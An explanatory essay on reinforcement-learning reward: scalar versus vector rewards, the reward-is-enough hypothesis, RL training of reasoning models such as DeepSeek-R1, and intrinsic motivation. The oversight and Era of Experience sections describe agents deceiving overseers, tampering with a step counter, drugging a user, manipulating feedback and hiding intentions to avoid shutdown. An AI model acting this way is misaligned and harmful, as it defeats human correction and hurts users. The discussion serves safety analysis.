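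This is a strong argument for the scalar side, because anyone who rejects weighted sums has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. The designer who rewards the smaller of her two totals in each episode rejects the last premise. Someone who cared about only one of her aims, whichever it was, would be indifferent between a certain (5, 5) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), but she prefers the certain result.

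Pitis adds the condition from his 2019 paper that today's preferences about tomorrow must match tomorrow's own. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of what happens from tomorrow on, under the two aims. Today the agent ranks those futures by

w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂

and tomorrow it ranks them by

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

If both weights are nonzero and V₁ and V₂ can vary freely, the two rankings agree only when γ₁ = γ₂. Pitis concludes that no Markov reward can consistently combine aims with different discount factors. No single γ(t) can shrink every difference in value by the amount that Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom requires.

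The solution is for the agent to multiply each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor after each step, so equal weights for work and play become 0.9 and 0.5. This is equivalent to using γ = 0.9 for both aims and lowering the reward for play each day, from 0.5 to about 0.28 and then 0.15. Play earns more than the 0.3 from work on the first day but less from the second day on, so the agent then works as planned.

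The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each aim, and in this example a clock would be enough. Defenders of scalar reward can fairly say that this is one more goal a single reward can express once the agent has memory. But each aim already had its own Markov reward, and memory became necessary only when they were added together. A household robot could run into this problem just because one member of the household is more patient than another.

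With changing weights, the first day's preferences also keep determining later choices. After ten days, the weight on play is less than 0.3% of the weight on work, and it keeps falling even if the agent or its owners have come to care more about play. As a compromise, Pitis suggests moving the weights part of the way back toward current preferences at each step.

Pitis tests the compromise on an agent whose preferences shift over ten steps towards playing once every ten days. When the agent keeps 90% of the old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every ten days. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 for the original plan and 2.635 if each day follows only its own preferences. Pitis also leaves open the possibility that all aims should share one correct discount factor, which would remove the difficulty.

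### Values that may not be comparable

All of these methods assume that the designer can say how much of one aim is worth a given amount of another. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to question this assumption. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. A walk on the beach and a breakfast might be incomparable in a similar way. Such pairs violate completeness, so Abel and colleagues conclude that a reward can encode only goals for which all outcomes are comparable.

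The natural reply is that an agent has to do something. If it can go for a walk or eat breakfast, it will do one of them, and an observer can describe the choice as a ranking. If the designer has no view on which is better, she can give the two options equal rewards and let the agent pick either.

But calling two options equal is a stronger claim than having no view on which is better. Suppose someone can't rank the walk and the breakfast, and the cook then adds fresh coffee, which makes the breakfast slightly better. If the two had been equal, the improved breakfast would now be better than the walk, but many people would still be unable to rank them. Single numbers can't represent this pattern, because if two options have equal numbers, improving one gives it the higher number.

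A vector of two numbers can represent these preferences. For example, the walk could be (3, 1), the breakfast (1, 3) and the breakfast with coffee (1, 4). One option is better than another only if it is at least as high on both numbers and higher on one. The coffee then improves the breakfast, but neither breakfast is better or worse than the walk. The agent can choose any option that no other option beats.

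This freedom can leave the agent worse off. If it has the breakfast with coffee, it may swap it for the walk, since neither is better, and then swap the walk for the plain breakfast for the same reason, losing the coffee and gaining nothing. The agent can prevent this by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse than that, or by settling every unclear comparison in advance. The second method produces a complete ranking, which a reward might then express, but the ranking would include judgements that the designer never made.

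### Oversight

Vamplew and colleagues would prefer a vector of rewards for safety even if a single number could express every goal. They compare an agent that maximises one simple reward without limit to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that consumes all the world's resources to make paperclips. They also think separate rewards are easier to specify and make an agent's decisions easier to explain. Separate rewards make it possible to explain which aims an agent traded off and what it would have done under a different trade-off, whereas the only explanation available with a single reward is that the action had the highest expected return.

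One proposal is a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent first learns a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs between aims, then selects one and follows it. An overseer reviews the results and can change the selection without retraining the agent. If the review reveals a missing aim, the designers add it and train the agent again.

A designer can get some of these benefits with a scalar reward. For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their separate values, so an agent can maximise one number and still track the value of each reward. A vector reward also doesn't help with an aim the designer forgot to include.

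Vamplew and colleagues would also like an agent to ask for help when it doesn't know which trade-off people want. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Suppose stopping the line is a loss of 10, and the owners are equally likely to count the parrot's death as a loss of 0 or 100. If the parrot will die unless the line stops, carrying on has an average loss of 50 and stopping has a loss of 10. Asking adds a loss of 2, but the line then stops only if the owners care about the parrot, so the average loss is 2 + 5 = 7.

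An agent that minimises expected cost would therefore ask the owners what they want, and it needs only a single number to do so. But it must be uncertain about what they want, and an agent that treats a fixed reward as the final statement of its goal has no such uncertainty. Asking is also less useful if the owners haven't decided how much the parrot matters compared with production. Vamplew and colleagues concede that human oversight may fail altogether if an agent becomes intelligent enough to deceive its overseers, but they argue that a system with separate rewards would at least be more transparent.

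## Is maximising reward enough to produce an intelligent agent?

The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns an agent's abilities rather than its goal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Sutton and their co-authors suppose that an agent has some reward, possibly a very simple one, and consider which abilities it would need to maximise that reward.

### The squirrel and the kitchen robot

"Reward is Enough" first gives the example of a squirrel whose brain works only to minimise hunger. To do this well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember where they are. It also has to mislead other squirrels about its stores, which takes some social skill. The second example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. A person might measure this by inspecting the kitchen now and then. The robot has to tell dirty plates from clean ones, but it could do better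 by also listening to conversation for signs of a coming mess, or by persuading children to make less of one.

Researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as labelling pictures correctly for perception. Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward better explains why an agent needs each ability. An animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs because crocodiles might eat it, and a mistake is more dangerous when it is swimming than when it is walking. They also argue that pursuing a single reward requires the abilities to work together. Early Go programs treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and their designers had great trouble combining the parts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to handle all of them together, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

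On this view, the choice of reward matters little. Even an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects may need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually start a company that quarries and shapes pebbles.

*Reward is enough* hypothesises that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving to maximise reward. It also conjectures that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would acquire those abilities in practice. The hypothesis could be true even if nobody ever built such an agent.

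### Does it say more than that useful abilities are useful?

The hypothesis claims that in rich environments, an agent needs most abilities to maximise almost any reward. Without this claim it would be empty, because if an agent can't earn the most reward without a certain ability, the agent that earns the most must have it. Silver and colleagues point out that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving reward for every grammatical sentence, but say they mean something much stronger. They expect an agent to learn language even when its reward isn't defined in terms of language. This could be false, and would be in an environment where the agent has nobody to talk to.

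The evidence from nature is mixed. Squirrels live in the same world as people and survive without grammar, so a rich world and a need for food aren't enough to produce it. Silver and colleagues can answer that every agent has a limited brain and a particular body, and that the best behaviour a squirrel's brain can produce may not include grammar. But then an agent's abilities depend on its capacity as well as its reward and environment, and the hypothesis includes no estimate of how much capacity is enough.

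The abilities an agent needs to maximise reward also depend on how heavily it discounts future reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per pebble, and can either gather 100 pebbles a day by hand or spend 200 days building a quarry that then yields 10,000 a day. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day, the discounted return is 10,000 from gathering by hand and about 134,000 from the quarry. With γ = 0.9, it is 1,000 from gathering by hand and less than 0.0001 from the quarry. The world and the reward are the same in both cases, but the robot needs engineering skills to maximise its return only when γ = 0.99.

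### From the best behaviour to what learning finds

Even the patient robot may never find the quarry. Each day it builds, it ends up with 100 fewer pebbles and sees no sign of progress. If it tossed a coin every morning to decide whether to gather or build, its chance of building on all of the first 200 days would be less than one in 10⁶⁰.

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning can fail in artificially constructed environments. They suggest several things that might help. An agent can estimate the value of intermediate states, which lets it recognise progress before it receives a reward. It can learn to predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan, and it can learn by watching other agents. It may also start with some knowledge. A newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had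 time to learn that lions are dangerous, so that behaviour has to come from evolution.

These are good answers, but they weaken the claim that reward is enough. Reward is enough given the right starting knowledge, a helpful environment and a good learning algorithm, so the conjecture depends on how much those other things contribute to the agent's intelligence. Language models are a good place to study this because researchers can measure what a model could do before it received any reward.

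### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers used to then train the model to imitate worked examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, left out the examples. They took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, told it to write out its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to the format. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

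The training method compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. If 2 attempts out of 16 are correct and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.125. The correct attempts are 0.875 above the average, so the model becomes more likely to produce answers like them. The incorrect attempts are 0.125 below it, so answers like them become less likely.

On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The score reached 86.7% when Guo and colleagues took the most common answer from several attempts. The model's responses also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

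R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, since nothing in its reward required readable prose. To make the final model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added thousands of conversational examples, further supervised training, and rewards for helpfulness. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how much users might like its responses, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%, while its AIME score ended at 79.8%, only slightly above R1-Zero's. This fits the hypothesis fairly well, because the model acquired the narrow abilities that its narrow environment required. It gives the conjecture less support, because Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can bring out.

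### Did the reward add anything new?

The main evidence that such training adds little comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and others found that training often improves pass@1 but fails to raise pass@k when k is large, and sometimes lowers it.

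To see how both can happen, suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts, and training raises its success rate to 50% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 25%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

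The training method helps to explain this. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward, so none is above average and there is nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would get a group of 16 with at least one success less than 2% of the time, so it learns least from the problems that most need a new idea.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how few tokens a pretrained model needs from its trained version to match it. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answer 120 AIME problems, and inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, which happened at about 4% of token positions. They also tried making the model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word.

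| What wrote the answer | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10.00% |
| Pretrained model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, using its own likeliest token at disagreements | 14.74% |
| Pretrained model, using the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, and borrowing one word recovered about a third. With 256 attempts, the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so training had also made the model's attempts less varied.

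These results show that the change is sparse, but not that it is small. An average chess player would win many more games if a grandmaster chose one move in 25, but that would not mean the grandmaster knew only a little more than the player. Each borrowed token also affects everything written after it, and the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the pretrained model's. Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that training only makes a model more likely to give answers that already had high probability. A sampling method that favours those answers directly did not consistently improve results on the AIME problems. But with this method more answers reached the length limit before they were finished, so a better sampler might do more.

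*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that training can build chains of reasoning that the pretrained model did not have, by improving the separate steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem 36% of the time. This ability can be called new even though the model had a tiny chance of success before training, because if any chance were enough, a program that typed random characters would already have the ability to write every proof.

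Both sides have a point, and much depends on whether training includes problems of the right difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes using a curriculum to get past the limit, arguing that reward needs some outside structure before a model can learn anything from it. Pretraining matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models, whose pretraining had suited them to mathematics and science, generalised in those subjects even from scarce data or noisy rewards. Llama models stopped improving early and could not cope with even moderately noisy rewards.

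A model that answers correctly may also lack abilities that seem to come with a correct answer. When it is rewarded only for answers, it needs to reason only if it has no easier way to get them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests, among other things, whether a second model can work out the answer from the stated reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding answers isn't enough to make the reasoning checkable or to make the answer depend on it.

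None of these models learned from reward alone, so although they strongly suggest that reward can greatly improve an agent that already knows a lot, they are poor evidence that trial and error could have supplied that knowledge. AlphaZero did learn without human games, but the games it played had a few exact rules, and because it played against itself, its opponent was always at the right level.

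### Does a language model have a goal?

Sutton told Patel that next-word prediction gives a language model no real goal. His remark extends a point in *Reward is enough* (2021), which argued that prediction can help an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. A model that advises someone on her diet, for example, may never find out whether she lost weight, so it can't learn to give advice that works.

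One reply is that pretraining is only the first stage of training. R1-Zero received reward for correct answers and changed its behaviour to get more reward, which is what having a goal means in reinforcement learning. On this view, pretraining is like the gazelle's inborn fear of lions, in that it provides knowledge that makes later learning possible. Sutton could accept this and still object that the goal is very limited, because it ends with each problem, and that the model stops learning once people are using it.

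Sutton's own definition of a goal, which he took from Dennett, causes more problems for his argument. Under this definition, a system has a goal if assuming that it has one helps an observer understand it. A programmer can often anticipate her coding assistant's next step by assuming that it is trying to fix a bug. If that assumption helps her understand the assistant, then the assistant has a goal, however its developers trained it.

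Even if language models lack goals, it would be unclear how capable they can become. Some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect a great deal from them, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

### The Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI trained on human data is running out of good data and can't discover what no human knows. An agent trained on the best human reasoning of 300 years ago would have thought about physics in Newton's terms and needed experiments to get further. They would instead build agents that learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience, act on the world directly, and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

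They also want grounded rewards, which measure what happens after an agent acts, such as whether people liked the cake baked from its recipe. If an expert instead marks the recipe before anyone has baked it, the agent can never find a recipe better than she can recognise. Exam results, heart rates, energy use and carbon dioxide levels could all serve as grounded rewards.

A single signal of this kind wouldn't let people direct an agent to do whatever they want, so Silver and Sutton add a second level, a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs the reward as a single number. For example, if a user asks to get fitter, the network combines her sleep, steps and heart rate into a reward. If she is unhappy with the results, her feedback changes the network.

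Suppose the reward is initially 0.5 for each extra hour of sleep and 0.5 for each extra thousand steps. The agent persuades the user to take midnight walks, which add 4,000 steps but reduce sleep by two hours, for a reward of 2 − 1 = 1. When the user reports that she is exhausted, the weights change to 0.8 for sleep and 0.2 for steps. The same walks now give a reward of 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, so the agent stops suggesting them. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards gradually like this, before an agent told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, meaning that the agent's goals may still differ from its users' goals.

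### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that agents of this kind are coming but thinks the plan for directing them would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he imagines an agent that takes the user's step counter and attaches it to a paint shaker. Any positive weight on steps in the example above would reward this. If steps were removed from the reward, sleep would remain, and the agent could drug the user to increase it. The second level only chooses among rewards, so it doesn't help if the agent can cheat on all of them. The agent could also use force or manipulation to get favourable feedback from the user.

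On a DeepMind podcast, Silver had said of the paperclip case that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change course as soon as people showed distress. He added that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that engineers already respond to problems in this way. They train an agent, see what goes wrong, switch it off and change the reward. He expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to see being switched off as an obstacle and to hide its intentions until nobody can stop it.

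He doesn't make the same claim about the language models of 2025, which he thinks get much of their good behaviour from the people whose text they learned from. In a later post, *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that developers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. Silver and Sutton's reward is a neural network that could read plain instructions, so this objection seems less damaging to their plan than to simpler ones. But the agent could still learn to fool the network.

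Byrnes argues persuasively that no simple combination of measurements is safe to maximise without limit. But his prediction of catastrophe also requires the agent to pursue the reward, or something equally harmful, and to become able to resist correction before people notice the problem. He thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, and asks Silver and Sutton to write one down so that others can look for the flaws.

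Neither Sutton nor Silver appears to have done so. Sutton answered Byrnes on X in April 2025, and his OaK design of that August concerns how an agent sets itself subtasks under a given reward, not how to make the reward safe. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to build agents that learn from experience. He compared human data to a fossil fuel and self-taught systems to a renewable one in an interview with Wired, reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, when it had no established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). By September it had hired several of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, including Junhyuk Oh to run reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

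### Two foundations without reward

Other researchers doubt that reward is the right place to start. Active inference, which grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, describes an agent that acts to avoid surprise. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), where p(o) is how strongly the agent expects it. If an animal expects a normal body temperature with probability 0.9 and a dangerous fever with probability 0.01, the surprises are about 0.1 and 4.6, so the animal acts to stay cool. In a common version of the theory, the agent picks the policy π with the lowest value of

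G(π) = −E[log p(o)] − E[information gained about the world]

The first term acts as a reward, because a designer could give an ordinary agent a reward of log p(o) at each step and get the same preferences. Minimising surprise could also direct an agent towards a goal such as checkmate, if the designer made checkmate the observation that the agent expects. *Reward is enough* seems to overlook this when it objects that minimising surprise can't direct an agent towards a wide range of goals. But the designer would then have to choose p(o), which is as hard as choosing a reward.

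The real difference is in the second term. Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know which of two equally likely doors is the right one, and a porter can tell it. The answer is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69 to an active inference agent, even if the customer has cancelled the order. An agent that maximises task reward asks only when the answer could increase its reward. Active inference would count as a better foundation only if it were shown that valuing information for its own sake produces more capable agents than valuing it for its uses, and that expectations are easier to get right than rewards.

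Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, remove the reward function. Their example is a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst, and needs a key to open a door in the mountains. They argue that a single value for all of this stops being valid whenever the task or the world changes, and doesn't show which events the badger will cause.

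They replace the reward with two probabilities. For action a in state x, f_g(x, a) is the probability of achieving the goal there, and f_c(x, a) is the probability of not violating a constraint. From these they compute the best possible chance of success:

κ(x) = max over a of [f_g f_c + (1 − f_g) f_c E κ(x′)]

The badger either succeeds now without breaking a constraint, or survives to try again from the next state x′. If it has a 90% chance of surviving the walk to its friend and a 95% chance of surviving the last step, where it achieves its goal, then its overall chance of success is κ = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Among the actions with the highest chance of success, it takes the quickest. It also records where and when each plan is likely to succeed or fail, so it can join plans together. If it can fetch the honey with probability 0.9, and then the flowers from there with probability 0.8, it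 can do both with probability 0.72, whereas two returns of 6.2 and 3.12 can't be combined this way without knowing what they stand for.

The equation for κ is closer to reward maximisation than the paper's wording suggests. It is a reward of f_g f_c followed by a discount of (1 − f_g) f_c, which is the form in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, so a Markov reward can express the main goal. The rule about speed, however, is a lexicographic ordering, which breaks the continuity axiom. Under this rule, the badger would take a year longer for the slightest gain in safety.

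The case for Ringstrom and Schrater's approach must depend on what their agents can do. They argue that no known way of breaking up a value function can solve a game as large as *The Legend of Zelda*, even with a perfect model of its rules. They would need to show that their method can, and that it still works when the agent has to learn the model and gets parts of it wrong. They would also need to handle goals with no point at which the agent has succeeded, such as delivering as many parcels as possible, and to explain where an agent's goals come from. They use empowerment to try to explain the origin of goals. Empowerment is a form of intrinsic motivation that measures how much an agent can influence what happens to it.

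## What separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward?

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without getting food, water or anything else for solving them. They learned to undo a complicated set of latches without mistakes. Harlow concluded that the monkeys had a drive to manipulate objects and described their motivation as intrinsic. Reinforcement learning researchers later borrowed the term.

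### What drive theory could not explain

Harlow's result contradicted a leading theory of the time, Clark Hull's, which traced all behaviour to needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. Hull held that a thirsty animal has a drive to drink, and that whatever reduces this drive rewards the behaviour that came just before. Things that regularly precede water, such as the sight of a trough, also become rewarding because the animal learns to associate them with water.

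*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes other results that didn't fit. Hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and rats would cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) mentions an experiment in which mice learned actions that only made a click or moved a platform in their cage.

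A learned link with food is unlikely to explain why these animals explored, although a follower of Hull could argue that exploring had become rewarding because it had led them to food before. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn such a link. Learned rewards also lose their power unless the original reward keeps following them, whereas exploring stays attractive without any food.

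Some psychologists added drives for curiosity, manipulation and activity to Hull's list. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were too different from hunger to count as drives. They don't come from a lack of anything in the body, and no single act satisfies them as a meal satisfies hunger. An animal that seeks out novelty also seems to be increasing its curiosity, although in Hull's theory only a reduction in a drive is rewarding. White instead proposed a general need for competence, the ability to deal effectively with the world.

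Daniel Berlyne suggested that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity arouse curiosity, and thought that animals prefer them in moderate amounts. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci later defined intrinsic motivation as doing something "because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable", and extrinsic motivation as doing it for a separate outcome. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students doing the same maths homework, one out of interest and the other for a good grade.

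### Four ways to draw the line

This definition is hard to apply to a machine, because a reinforcement learning agent does everything to increase its return and nobody can ask it what it enjoys. Suppose the delivery robot still earns 10 for each parcel, but also gets small rewards for charging a low battery, entering a corridor it has never visited, and receiving a customer's praise. There are four obvious ways to decide which of the small rewards are intrinsic.

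One way to separate them is to ask which machine computes the reward, and to call a reward intrinsic if the robot's own computer does. All three rewards are then intrinsic, even the one for praise, because the robot has to recognise the customer's words. If customers instead pressed a button in an app and a server sent the robot a number, the reward for praise would become extrinsic, although the robot would learn exactly the same thing from it. *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) therefore treats the distinction between internal and external reward as separate from that between intrinsic and extrinsic reward.

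If every reward written by the designer counted as extrinsic, all three would be extrinsic, along with almost every other reward in a computer program. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) classifies rewards by source (human or AI) and separately as intrinsic or extrinsic, and lists examples of all four combinations. In one method, a language model suggests goals that suit the agent's situation, and the agent earns a reward for achieving them. The paper counts this reward as intrinsic, but it counts a reward based on a language model's preferences between behaviours as extrinsic.

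A more useful test is whether the reward depends on what particular signals mean. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, by Oudeyer and Kaplan, draws on Berlyne's theory to define an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever those stimuli mean. The novelty reward meets this definition because it compares the present corridor with the ones in the robot's memory. If someone erased that memory, every corridor would earn the reward again. The rewards for charging and praise wouldn't change, because they depend on signals that mean the battery is filling up or the customer is pleased.

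The remaining test is what the reward is for. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, note an earlier usage in which extrinsic rewards define a specific task. The delivery robot's task is to deliver parcels, and the novelty reward only helps it learn how, so that reward is intrinsic by this test. The charging reward is intrinsic too, because charging helps with deliveries but is not itself a delivery. Praise could be either, depending on whether the designer wants the robot to please customers or just uses their comments to guide its learning.

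| Test | Charging | Novelty | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine computes it (the robot's) | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Who wrote it (the designer) | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| What it refers to | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Its purpose, if the task is delivery | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Depends on the designer's aim |

The last two tests also give different results for novelty if the robot's job changes. For a robot that has to map a building, finding new corridors is the task, so the novelty reward is extrinsic by purpose. It still refers to what the robot knows, so it remains intrinsic by reference. As with the penalty for a robot arm's jerky motion, the reward function could be identical for both jobs.

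Whether a reward seems intrinsic also depends on whose purpose is considered. The designer adds the novelty reward so that the robot will find customers sooner, which is a separate outcome and sounds extrinsic by Ryan and Deci's definition. But the robot gets the reward for entering a new corridor whether or not it finds a customer there. Similarly, a young animal can play without pursuing survival or reproduction, even though intrinsic motivation might have evolved because it builds knowledge and skills that later help with both, according to *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*.

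### The environment inside an animal

Barto and several colleagues redrew the standard diagram of reinforcement learning to fit animals better. In the old diagram, a part of the environment called the critic computes the reward.

The new diagram divides the environment in two. The external environment sends sensations to the animal and receives its actions. The animal contains a reinforcement learning agent and an internal environment, which includes the critic. The internal environment gives the agent states and reward signals, and the agent returns decisions. For example, when the agent decides to move in a certain way, the muscles, which are part of the internal environment, carry out the movement.

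Barto follows the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who uses "reward" for an object or event that makes an animal come back for more, such as food, and "reward signal" for what neurons produce in response. The signal always arises within the animal, but its trigger may be external, such as a pat on the head or water when the animal is thirsty, or internal, such as a memory.

Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic reward can't be separated by location, because both involve the animal's internal and external environments. Harlow's monkeys needed a puzzle in front of them, and how rewarding food is depends on how full the animal is. Barto does see a looser connection between intrinsic reward and the internal environment, because novelty and surprise depend on memories and expectations, which are part of that environment. He thinks the two kinds of reward differ only in degree,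 according to how directly they relate to evolutionary success.

### Does the environment hand out reward?

Some researchers still disagree with Sutton and Barto's rule that reward comes from outside the agent. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a 2025 blog post, takes up a complaint by Yoav Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii on X. The post argues that an animal has no direct access to the world and must infer everything from its senses. Just as the brain constructs colour from the signals that light produces, it must infer from changes in the world that something good has happened. The post concludes that reward belongs in the agent, but that intrinsic reward is a poor remedy because a reward that comes entirely from the agent breaks the framework's own rule.

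The redrawn diagram resolves most of this by placing the inference inside the animal, as the post recommends, but outside the component that learns to make decisions. The boundary separates what that component can change at will from what it can't, so it doesn't have to follow the skin. A hungry person can't decide to feel full, even though her own brain produces the feeling, and she can't make a dull book surprising by wanting it to be.

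The complaint is more convincing as a criticism of the vocabulary. Singh and colleagues themselves call the standard picture seriously misleading for anyone who wants to relate it to animals. The boundary can also be less clear than the reply implies, because control comes in degrees. If the delivery robot is rewarded for believing that a parcel has arrived, and it can affect that belief by choosing where to point its camera, it has some control over its reward.

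### Primary and secondary reward

Psychologists call built-in rewards primary and learned rewards secondary. One might suppose that food is a primary reward, built in by evolution, and that exploration is a secondary reward, learned by each animal. In reinforcement learning, the value function provides secondary reward. If the robot has learned that a lift usually leads to a customer, reaching the lift raises its expected return, and this rise reinforces the actions that brought it there.

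Suppose the robot values the lift at 8, and then the customer moves away. If each wasted trip halves the estimate, the value falls to 4, then 2, then 1, and the robot loses its reason to go there. Psychologists call this process "extinction".

The novelty reward for a corridor also disappears, but only because the corridor is no longer new. The next unfamiliar corridor brings the full reward, even if all the earlier ones were dead ends. Singh and colleagues therefore class intrinsic reward as primary, meaning it is present from the start of the agent's life. It can also produce secondary rewards. For example, if closed doors often lead to unfamiliar rooms, the robot will learn to value finding one.

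### Knowledge and competence

Oudeyer and Kaplan classify intrinsic rewards by what they measure. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how well the agent can predict or model its environment, and competence-based rewards depend on how well it can achieve goals it sets itself. A robot with a knowledge-based reward might watch a door to learn when it opens, while one with a competence-based reward might practise opening it. Oudeyer and Kaplan also describe "morphological" rewards, which depend on patterns in the sensor readings, such as two sensors changing together, regardless of what the agent can predict or do.

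Knowledge-based rewards can have different effects. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* gives the example of rewarding a robot in proportion to how much its predictions improve. If the robot were rewarded for accurate predictions instead, it could earn a lot of reward by staring at a blank wall. Baldassarre and colleagues distinguish novelty from surprise. A corridor the robot has never seen is novel even if the robot had no expectations about it, while a familiar door that is unexpectedly locked is surprising but not novel.

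Researchers disagree about whether knowledge or competence is more fundamental. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed artificial curiosity in the early 1990s, holds that intrinsic motivation serves to improve the agent's model of the world. Barto thinks prediction is useful only because it helps with control. We can't control the weather, for example, but a forecast lets us cancel a picnic. Some evidence from one setting supports Barto. Baldassarre and colleagues report that when signals for deciding which skill a robot should practise were compared, the best ones measured improvement in the skill itself, not errors in predicting the effects of actions.

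*Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* argues that rewards based on surprise miss an important kind of human curiosity. The night sky is among the most predictable things we see, yet people have studied it for millennia. Another example is an imaginary stone that pours out a constant stream of blood. After a day or two the stream would be completely predictable, but a scientist might spend her life trying to explain it.

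The post allows that some other intrinsic reward might produce this wish to understand. One candidate is Schmidhuber's later theory, which rewards an agent for compressing its observations into a shorter description. An agent that replaced a long table of planetary positions with a few laws of motion would earn a reward even if its predictions got no better. The stone is harder for this theory to explain, because "a constant stream of blood" is already a short description. The theory could explain the scientist's interest only if she were trying to compress everything she knew, because the stone would then be an exception to the rest of her physics.

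### Hunger, thirst and batteries

Rewards that resemble hunger are the hardest to classify. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent has internal quantities that it should keep near a target, much as a body maintains its temperature, and it earns a reward for bringing them closer. This turns Hull's drive reduction into a reward function. If h is the robot's battery level in per cent and the target is 100, the designer could use

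D(h) = (100 − h)²/100

reward = D(h before) − D(h after)

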